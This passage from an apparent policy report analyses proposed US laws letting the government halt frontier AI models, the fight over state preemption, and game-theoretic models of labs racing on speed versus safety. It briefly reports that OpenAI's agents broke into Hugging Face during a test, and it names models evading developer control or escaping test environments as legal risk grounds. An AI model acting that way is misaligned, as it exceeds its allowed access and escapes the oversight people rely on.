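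Anthropic says it also wants penalties. On the day the essay came out, its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block any that prove unsafe. That deals with Karpf's complaint about enforcement, but the market leader would still be helping to write the law. The endorsements from OpenAI, Google and Musk are some evidence that the plan is not a trap for Anthropic's competitors, although a company that is behind Anthropic may welcome anything that slows it down.

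The AI Futures Project considers the plan too weak unless it leads to a long international slowdown, and Amodei's own numbers support that criticism. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but by Lifland's estimates, even the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would gain only a few months. Most of the extra time would have to come from agreements that do not exist yet.

Amodei replies that a complete pause is infeasible and that a modest slowdown is still worth having. He is probably right that a pause is politically infeasible, since the president would accept only a voluntary accord. But the time safety research needs doesn't depend on what is politically feasible. If safety research needs a year, the measures now on offer fall well short, and Amodei would have to get much more from Congress and Beijing than he has so far.

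Other critics think that even a modest slowdown would give China the lead. Limits on American labs would not bind Chinese ones, which could use the time to catch up and might then release stronger models with fewer safeguards. Trump believes that whoever wins AI wins, so he is unlikely to give up any advantage.

Amodei proposes keeping the most advanced chips from China so that American labs have a large enough lead to give up some of it for safety. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices relatively little strategic advantage. That holds only while the lead lasts, so a slowdown confined to democratic countries would have to end when the lead did, unless China joined it.

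The chip controls make it harder to persuade China to join. A government that cannot buy the best chips may see a shared limit on the pace of AI development as a way to keep it permanently behind. If the United States lifted the controls to get a deal, it could lose the lead that makes slowing down seem safe. Amodei's third step therefore depends largely on whether China's leaders come to want limits for their own reasons, such as fear of losing control of their models.

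## Bills in Congress to let the government halt AI models

A federal statute could make every American lab stop or slow down at the same time, and no lab would risk an antitrust suit by obeying it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted several bills that would let the government halt a model, but Congress had passed none of them.

### What federal law allows now

An American company does not need a general license to release a frontier model. President Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity expressly did not authorize such a license, and the review it set up is voluntary. No federal statute gives an agency standing power to block a general-purpose model because it is unsafe.

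The government can already halt some models under existing law. In June the Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and the Institute for Law & AI concluded that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework. Export law governs foreigners' access to technology, so it is better suited to a model that a foreign spy might exploit than to one that might help an American make a weapon. An official worried about the second kind of model has to use a power that Congress created for another purpose.

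### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July. An order could cover a lab's training and internal use as well as its releases.

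The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
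- evading the control of its developer or user.

Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", so a risk can qualify before any disaster is close. A secretary could argue that a model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen presents the risk from the day it goes on sale, even if nobody has yet tried to make one with it.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The lab would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The order would take effect on delivery and last at most 45 days. To keep the model offline longer, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. The final order would last up to 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

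A lab could ask for a hearing within ten days of the provisional order, and the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it. But the secretary could choose the hearing officer. Until there was a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

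The largest labs would also have to hire a government-licensed outside evaluator. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

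The bill would also take some power away from the government. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export letter for that purpose, though it might still claim that its real concern was foreign access.

A hostile secretary could misuse the provisional order. It could keep a model offline for 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline, and the lab could not appeal to a judge during that time. The bill offers some protection by barring a second provisional order on the same facts and requiring the secretary to send Congress the basis for each order within three days. In June, by contrast, four House members had to write to the commerce secretary to ask what evidence he had.

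### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill has the same damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 people killed or injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

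The big difference is that Commerce could not halt a model itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, it would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, as Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

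Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. Labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators in such a system to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would reduce that risk by letting the government revoke a bad evaluator's license, but labs would still hire the firms that judge them.

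Anthropic's draft is also weaker than what its chief executive had asked for four months earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block any that presented "unacceptable risks" in four areas. The draft replaced "unacceptable" with "imminent" and omits his fourth area, AI systems automating AI research, from its grounds for blocking a model. However, Hashim considers the draft's provisions on lab security, escapes from test environments and automated research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

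Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court requirement by comparing it with how the government handles urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the argument should wait until the model has been taken down. He added that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the company.

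Anthropic has good reason to fear arbitrary officials after what happened in June, but requiring a judge's approval to restrain them has a serious drawback, because it can delay a halt. How much the delay matters depends on the type of release. A judge who rules a month late can still have every copy of a model switched off if the lab hosts it, but not if the lab has published the weights. A bill could sensibly let Commerce act first when the weights are published and make it wait for a judge when the lab hosts the model, but neither bill makes this distinction.

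### What Amodei and Altman proposed in November

On November 30 Amodei outlined a law with five principles:

1. risk assessment requirements;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. pacing the frontier of AI.

The fourth and fifth go beyond both bills, which deal with one dangerous model at a time. A speed limit would apply even if no model had failed a test. Amodei, for example, wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research.

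He also moved away from his company's draft, which would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In November he wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over carelessness.

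Later the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become, along with shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models, Lotz reported. A limit on intelligence could prevent a model from being built, which a power to block releases cannot do. But someone would have to measure intelligence well enough to enforce the limit, and a model well below it could still be dangerous if it were good at biology.

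| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's essays | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a halt | Secretary of commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The government, after outside testing | Unclear |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe | Unacceptable risk; separate limits on speed | A model above the agreed limit |
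| What officials must prove | A preliminary determination, then written findings | A full case in court | Unclear | Unclear |
| Length | 45 days, then 90 at a time | No fixed term reported | Unclear for a halt; 60 to 90 days' wait before use in AI research | Until the limit moves |
| State laws | Overrides those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides much the same laws | Mostly left alone | Unclear |

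A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to a different department, Homeland Security, which could order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. The bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would also make the companies build the technical means for shutting down or slowing their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar shutdown requirement.

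### A dangerous model two weeks from release

Suppose a large American lab plans to release a model in 14 days. The lab's outside evaluator concludes today that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The lab disagrees and still intends to release it.

Under current law, the government could ask the lab to delay the release. If the lab refused, the Commerce Department could send an export letter like the one Anthropic received, but the letter would directly restrict only foreign users, and a judge might find it unlawful. California could fine the lab up to $1 million if the release broke the lab's own published safety plan.

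Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have to alert the secretary by day 3 if it judged the risk imminent. If the secretary gave the lab a week to respond and then issued a provisional order on day 10, that order would block the release. If the lab requested a hearing on day 20, the last possible day, the secretary would have until day 50 to decide. The provisional order would lapse on day 55, leaving at least five days after the decision to issue a final order. A final order issued on day 50 could keep the model off the market until day 140, or longer if renewed.

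If the evaluator thought the model was unsafe but the risk was not imminent, the emergency power would not apply. The lab would have 14 days after receiving the evaluator's report to describe how it would fix the problems, and by then its release date would have arrived.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would also hear from the evaluator by day 3. It would then have 11 days to assemble its own evidence, file a petition and get a ruling. The lab could release the model on day 14 unless a judge ordered otherwise. The judge might read "imminent" more strictly than a secretary would, and require evidence that someone was about to use the model for an attack.

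The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order the model shut down if the department considered it dangerous enough. Amodei's principles would guarantee that outsiders had tested the model, but the government's power to stop it would depend on how Congress wrote those principles into law. His waiting period would not delay the model's sale, because it restricts only the lab's use of the model in research. Altman and Brockman's limit would apply only if the model was too intelligent overall, though their shared safety standards might cover its knowledge of biology.

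The lab is most likely to release on time under current law or Anthropic's draft. Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The draft is written to keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, so it could defeat suits like the one in which four advocacy groups are asking a judge to freeze development at five companies. The FRONTIER Act preserves general state laws that do not single out AI developers, probably including the laws California is using against OpenAI.

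### The fight over state laws

Members of both parties have sponsored bills to let the government halt dangerous AI models. Since 2025, Congress has been stuck more on preemption, the question of whether a federal law should override state laws, than on whether the government should have this power.

Supporters of preemption first tried to stop states from regulating AI without offering federal rules in return. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and another attempt stalled that December. Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and a month later signed an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" one, according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. The order directed officials to identify state laws to challenge, and Axios' *AI+ Government* predicted that California's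 and New York's frontier laws would be among the first. Opponents of preemption included Republican state lawmakers who wanted to pass their own AI bills.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that offered states federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year override of their laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have given $300 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, Gizmodo reported in *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation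 bill* quotes other opponents who wanted states to keep leading on AI.

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would override fewer state laws. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports, but could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The restrictions on states have no end date, however.

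OpenAI had suggested another bargain in June (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Congress would copy the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, then override the state laws. Companies would have one set of rules, and the public would lose little at first. But only Congress could tighten the rules if AI changed quickly, and it has acted more slowly than any of the three states.

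Cimino explained that preemption keeps returning because sponsors use it to win votes from members of Congress who have deep reservations about any AI law that does not restrain regulation. Each concession on state law then loses votes among members who trust the states more than Washington.

### Committees, the White House and campaign money

The FRONTIER Act also has to get through the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee. It was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Obernolte and Trahan, who sponsored it, both sit on Energy and Commerce, but the chair decides whether the committee votes. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January expires, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

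In the Senate, Republican majority leader John Thune, his colleague Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were nearly ready to propose a bill to let the government block AI models when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by the news service Newsquawk. Anthropic publicly supports letting the government block models, but it wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. The report relies on unnamed sources, but the objection fits the draft that leaked in October.

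The White House has not pushed for the power to compel AI companies. Trump prefers voluntary measures, and he may be reluctant to sign the FRONTIER Act because it would restrict his officials, who can now improvise as they did in June. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

AI companies and their critics have also spent money to influence elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light regulation and a single set of national rules, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million in backing. Its supporters included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who later joined Altman in proposing limits on superintelligence. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future's initial backing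 was about five times Anthropic's gift, though both figures were early commitments rather than campaign totals.

Calls for new restrictions on AI development continued despite the industry's spending. After the November elections, Lotz reported that these calls were growing and that power in Washington would soon shift. The new Democratic majority will choose committee chairs, who can schedule votes on pending bills.

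Democrats have so far backed different measures. Trahan wants the government to have the power to halt models in exchange for some preemption of state law, and Lieu wants a kill switch. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, has promised a bill to pause all AI development. The party's AI commission opposed Trahan's June draft, and may have objected specifically to its preemption. Democrats may find it easier to agree that the government should be able to stop a model than on what states should give up in return. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

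### Voters and data centers

In November 2026, voters in some towns decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers without waiting for Congress. Opponents of new data centers commonly object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes give residents leverage over the data centers that labs need to train models and serve customers, but they give no one power over a model itself. A lab that cannot build in one town can look for another or rent computing power elsewhere, and models already on sale stay on sale. If enough places refuse, computing power could become scarcer and more expensive, which would slow the whole industry somewhat. That slowdown would affect careful and careless labs alike, and hospital scheduling software as much as a system that can break into computers.

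Higher electricity bills and water use have little to do with dangerous models. A higher electricity bill is reason enough to vote against a data center, though Amodei suggested in June that hostility to data centers was largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI, which may be true of some voters. Companies can also win people over on electricity bills without changing any model, and Anthropic has already pledged to pay for the rate increases its data centers cause.

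## Why slowing down alone is costly

Congress has not passed a law requiring every lab to delay by the same amount, so each lab decides for itself whether to wait. A lab that waits bears most of the loss, while most of the benefit goes to people who have no say in the decision.

### One lab's six weeks

Suppose a lab could release a new model today or spend six more weeks making it safer. Waiting would cost $6 billion in profit margin, plus $4 billion from permanently losing customers to a competitor. The extra work would make a serious accident 1 percentage point less likely.

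If the accident would cost the lab itself $200 billion, the delay saves it $2 billion on average (1% of $200 billion) but costs it $10 billion, so a lab that cares only about its owners' money releases the model today.

If the accident would cost society $5 trillion, the same six-week delay is worth $50 billion to society. The delay costs the lab $10 billion, but a competitor earns $4 billion of that, so society loses only the other $6 billion. Customers also go without a better model for six weeks, a loss the lab's accounts don't include. Releasing today would be better for society only if the customers' loss exceeded $44 billion.

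The lab and society can agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do. Whether the six-week delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it reduces the chance of an accident. If it reduced that chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $5 billion to society, less than the $6 billion margin, and would be a mistake for everybody.

### Liability, a matching pause and a legal duty

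A liability law could make the lab pay for more of the damage. The lab would wait if it stood to lose at least $1 trillion, because 1% of that is $10 billion. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. The owners of a lab worth $300 billion have no financial reason to care whether an accident does $1 trillion of damage or $5 trillion.

An insurer could help by charging a lower premium to labs that wait. But Anthropic's IPO prospectus warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). The company is also unsure whether the liability limits in its contracts will hold up (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

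Suppose the lab now has an identical rival, and an accident at either lab would cost each of them $200 billion. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, so we assume half of the $6 billion comes back later. Each lab then gives up $3 billion but gains $4 billion because both models are safer. The table shows the lab's result in billions of dollars, compared with both releasing today.

| | Rival releases today | Rival waits |
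|---|---|---|
| **Lab releases today** | 0 | +6 |
| **Lab waits** | −8 | +1 |

The +6 is $4 billion from the rival's former customers and $2 billion from the rival's safer model. Each lab earns more by releasing today whatever the rival does, yet both would be better off if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait is hard to trust, since each lab gains $5 billion by breaking it.

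A legal duty on both labs would work if breaking it cost more than that $5 billion. A duty on one lab alone would need a penalty above $8 billion, because that lab would obey while its rival kept selling. Real penalties are much smaller. The FRONTIER Act's fines of $10 million a day would total $420 million over six weeks. The bill's prison terms for willful violators would probably deter a chief executive more than its fines would.

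### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

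The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But with *n* teams it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now carries an extra risk of *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

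*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The table uses the paper's formulas with *μ* = 1, where a team with no skill and no precautions can just match the most skilled team with full precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
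| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely in every column of the table. In one case outside the table, extra teams can reduce the danger. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then likely to be skilled enough not to take risks.

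Less intuitively, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to take chances. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. Real labs have moved in the opposite direction, at least since Elon Musk, who runs one of them, took OpenAI to trial.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

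*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

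This could explain why lab leaders call for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule for everyone relieves the pressure on each of them. The model also suggests that rationing computing power could make the outcome less safe. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the outcome safer, because they put some of the extra into safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a single lab can achieve. In the paper's model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

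| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab nearly stops, two respond | 35% at the other two | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab's near-total restraint therefore achieves 27% of what the common rule would, because a racing lab demands much more safety in return for another month of delay than the three labs would if they acted together. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk. A racing lab accepts the extra month only if it lowers that total by at least 0.083, whereas the three labs together would accept it for 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from competition for customers, and a smaller part comes from each lab counting only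 a third of the danger it adds.

The numbers are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the contest so that labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead, the common rule would lower it to about 4%. The gap would shrink from 69 points to 21, but the ranking would stay the same.

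The same model's results for the White House accord's safety controls are pessimistic. If every lab raised its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because safer labs would race faster.

The two models differ somewhat on how rivals react. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to safety makes competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, their response depends on how valuable winning is, and when winning is worth little, they respond to a little restraint by speeding up. A lab hoping to lead by example should seek evidence about its own competitors before relying on either result.

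A lab that pauses loses a month of its lead for every month it waits, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). It can later make up some of that time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. In the paper's scenario, a year's pause at the start reduces the danger, but a year's pause that begins after about month 13 increases it, because the lab spends that year holding a model that is already dangerous.

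### When slowing down can last

Some models give more hopeful results. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. It is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge.

The outcome depends on how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit (*α*), how fast a rival's progress lowers it (*β*), and how fast safety advances compared with a firm at full speed (*g*). The firms can keep to a safe pace if the rate of disaster in a race is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), but racing also remains stable until that rate exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

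- Below 0.5, racing is the only stable outcome of the two.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above 1, only the safe pace is stable.

Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. In the middle range, a small change in expectations could be enough. In one of the paper's examples from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

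Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, a safe pace therefore lasts only if the hidden period is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside labs could shorten that period.

Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models differ in whether competitors can react to each other. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so knowing a rival's strength only helps them judge when a gamble is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating by speeding up, which discourages it. Labs revise their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model fits them better on this point.

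*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler mathematics. Suppose winning is worth *W*, catastrophe is a loss of *D*, and the chance of catastrophe is *p*. If your rival pauses, building has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, compared with zero for pausing. Pausing is therefore better once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%.

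Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each side does best to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. Neither wants to cheat on a deal to pause, but each needs proof that the other is keeping it. The six-week example becomes a stag hunt if an accident would cost each lab between $700 billion and $1 trillion.

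The threshold is far higher in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). If players must commit to always being safe or always being unsafe, mutual safety is stable only when the risk from unsafe play is at least about 52%. Mutual unsafe play remains stable up to a risk of 92%. The threshold is higher mainly because a disaster in that game only wipes out a player's winnings.

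A limited-liability company is in much the same position as those players, since its owners cannot lose more than they invested. A chief executive who expects to die in the catastrophe has a reason to stop at a much lower level of risk. But one commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a leader might also hope superintelligence will save him from aging, which makes winning worth more to him.

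### Where real labs differ

Most of these models assume a large prize for whoever arrives first. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the runner-up gets nothing from its own work. In practice, leads have been short and customers can buy from several labs. OpenAI, for example, did not stay behind Google for long after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. In Gan's model, if the contest for customers were half as decisive, the three labs would use 8% of their computing power for research instead of 50%, and the risk would fall to 49%.

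Another common assumption is that the competitors are alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has two identical players who learn about safety at a fixed rate. Real labs disagree about how dangerous their models are, and the least worried one may race no matter what the others do. How fast a lab learns about safety also depends on the people and computing power it gives to safety research.

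More encouragingly, a lab does not have to maximize profit. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through a single share, so they can accept a loss that other investors would refuse, but they can also decide to race. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier to sustain if firms care about harm to the rest of society.

The models also simplify the sources of danger. Armstrong and colleagues consider only the risk from the winner's AI, but a lab in third place could cause a disaster too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any lab had won the race.

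### What the labs have at stake

Anthropic's prospectus gives a clearer idea of what a delay would cost. The company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. The second quarter accounted for $11.6 billion of that and brought the company's first operating profit, $974 million. Dina notes that the Financial Times reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

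At that pace, Anthropic's total revenue over six weeks was about $7.8 billion, so the example's $6 billion of lost margin is too high for a lab of this size that keeps selling its older models. A better estimate starts from revenue growth, which was about 45% from the second quarter to the third. If a delay pushed that growth back by six weeks, a quarter like the third would bring in roughly $2.6 billion less, and later quarters would also fall short while the growth lasted. This probably overstates the loss, because it assumes that all the growth depends on new models.

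Anthropic could afford that, since it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The larger worry is losing customers. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). But Anthropic's sales kept growing after Fable 5 went offline in June, which suggests that few customers leave for good over a short interruption.

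During a longer delay, a company still has to pay for computing power. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus put its total computing bill at $518 billion. At least $269 billion is due to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic paid the $518 billion in equal installments over ten years, it would owe about $6 billion every six weeks, whether or not it had a new model to sell.

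*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that this money "bets on speed" and prevents companies from slowing down. This claim is too strong for a short delay, since a lab can use the same chips to serve existing customers or do safety research. It is more convincing for a pause of a year or two, when revenue might stop growing while the payments continued. OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft create a similar problem.

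Anthropic's share offering gave its owners more to lose from both a delay and an accident. Before the company listed in November, people familiar with the plan expected it to raise $100 billion or more at a value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. A delay that cost $10 billion would take less than 1% of that value. The lab in the example waits without any law if an accident would cost it $1 trillion, and an accident that destroyed Anthropic would cost its owners more than that. But to choose to wait, they would have to believe that an accident could destroy the company and that waiting would make one less likely. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to a lawsuit and some pauses, but OpenAI is still in business.

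### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a lab adopts a good practice that wins it recruits or customers, and its rivals copy the practice to keep up. He accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but considers the Race to the Top a powerful way to counteract it.

Whether a practice spreads should depend on whether the recruits and customers it attracts are worth more than it costs. The lab in the six-week example loses $8 billion by delaying on its own. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so at a company of that size, better recruitment would have to be worth about $1.5 million per employee to make up for one delay. That is conceivable, since Karpf notes that competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. Eighty engineers worth $100 million each would cover the loss, but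 few delays are likely to attract that many.

What labs have done so far fits this calculation. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, and all the major labs had one by 2025. Publishing a framework demands little of a lab. Embedding evaluators takes more money and gives up some secrecy, and halting pre-training is the largest sacrifice. By early December, only Anthropic had clearly done either. Even the spread of safety frameworks may not support Amodei's argument, because labs may have written them to satisfy governments rather than to attract recruits.

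Pressure from employees is probably strongest at Anthropic. According to Nolan, the company warns in its prospectus that staff may lose morale or leave if they stop believing in its commitment to safety. Labs whose employees joined for other reasons face less of this risk.

Some customers prefer a careful supplier, but others break the supplier's rules. Anthropic estimated that rule-breaking customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion based on the reported third-quarter figure. A lab that catches such customers sooner gives up that revenue, and a more lenient competitor may gain it.

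Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy, because a leading lab has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. The added risk could be large. In Gan's model, adding a third lab to a race between two raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, even if the newcomer is no more reckless than the others. On those assumptions, a careful newcomer would have to make its rivals much safer just to offset the risk it added by joining.

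### Customers who are slow to adopt

The race models describe how quickly labs build AI. AI's effect on the rest of the economy also depends on how quickly people and organizations adopt it.

Customers can slow deployment without anyone ordering them to. A hospital that buys a system for reading scans has to test it on its own patients, connect it to its records, train its staff and settle who is responsible for a missed tumor. A better model would shorten few of these steps. The hospital also has less to lose than a lab by waiting, since it can buy the newer model later and learn from other hospitals' mistakes.

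This brake already affects more of the economy than any pause by a lab, but it slows some companies more than others. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year in 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, so many companies are not waiting to buy. But buying a model is easier than reorganizing work around it, and firms that check what AI agents do can move only as fast as their reviewers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that human reviewers may be unable to keep up, which will tempt some firms to stop checking.

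Slow adoption offers little protection against the dangers that most worry the labs. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers doesn't face the delays that a hospital does, such as retraining staff or waiting for a committee's approval. The labs adopt new models fastest, because they can use each model to help develop the next before any customer has seen it.
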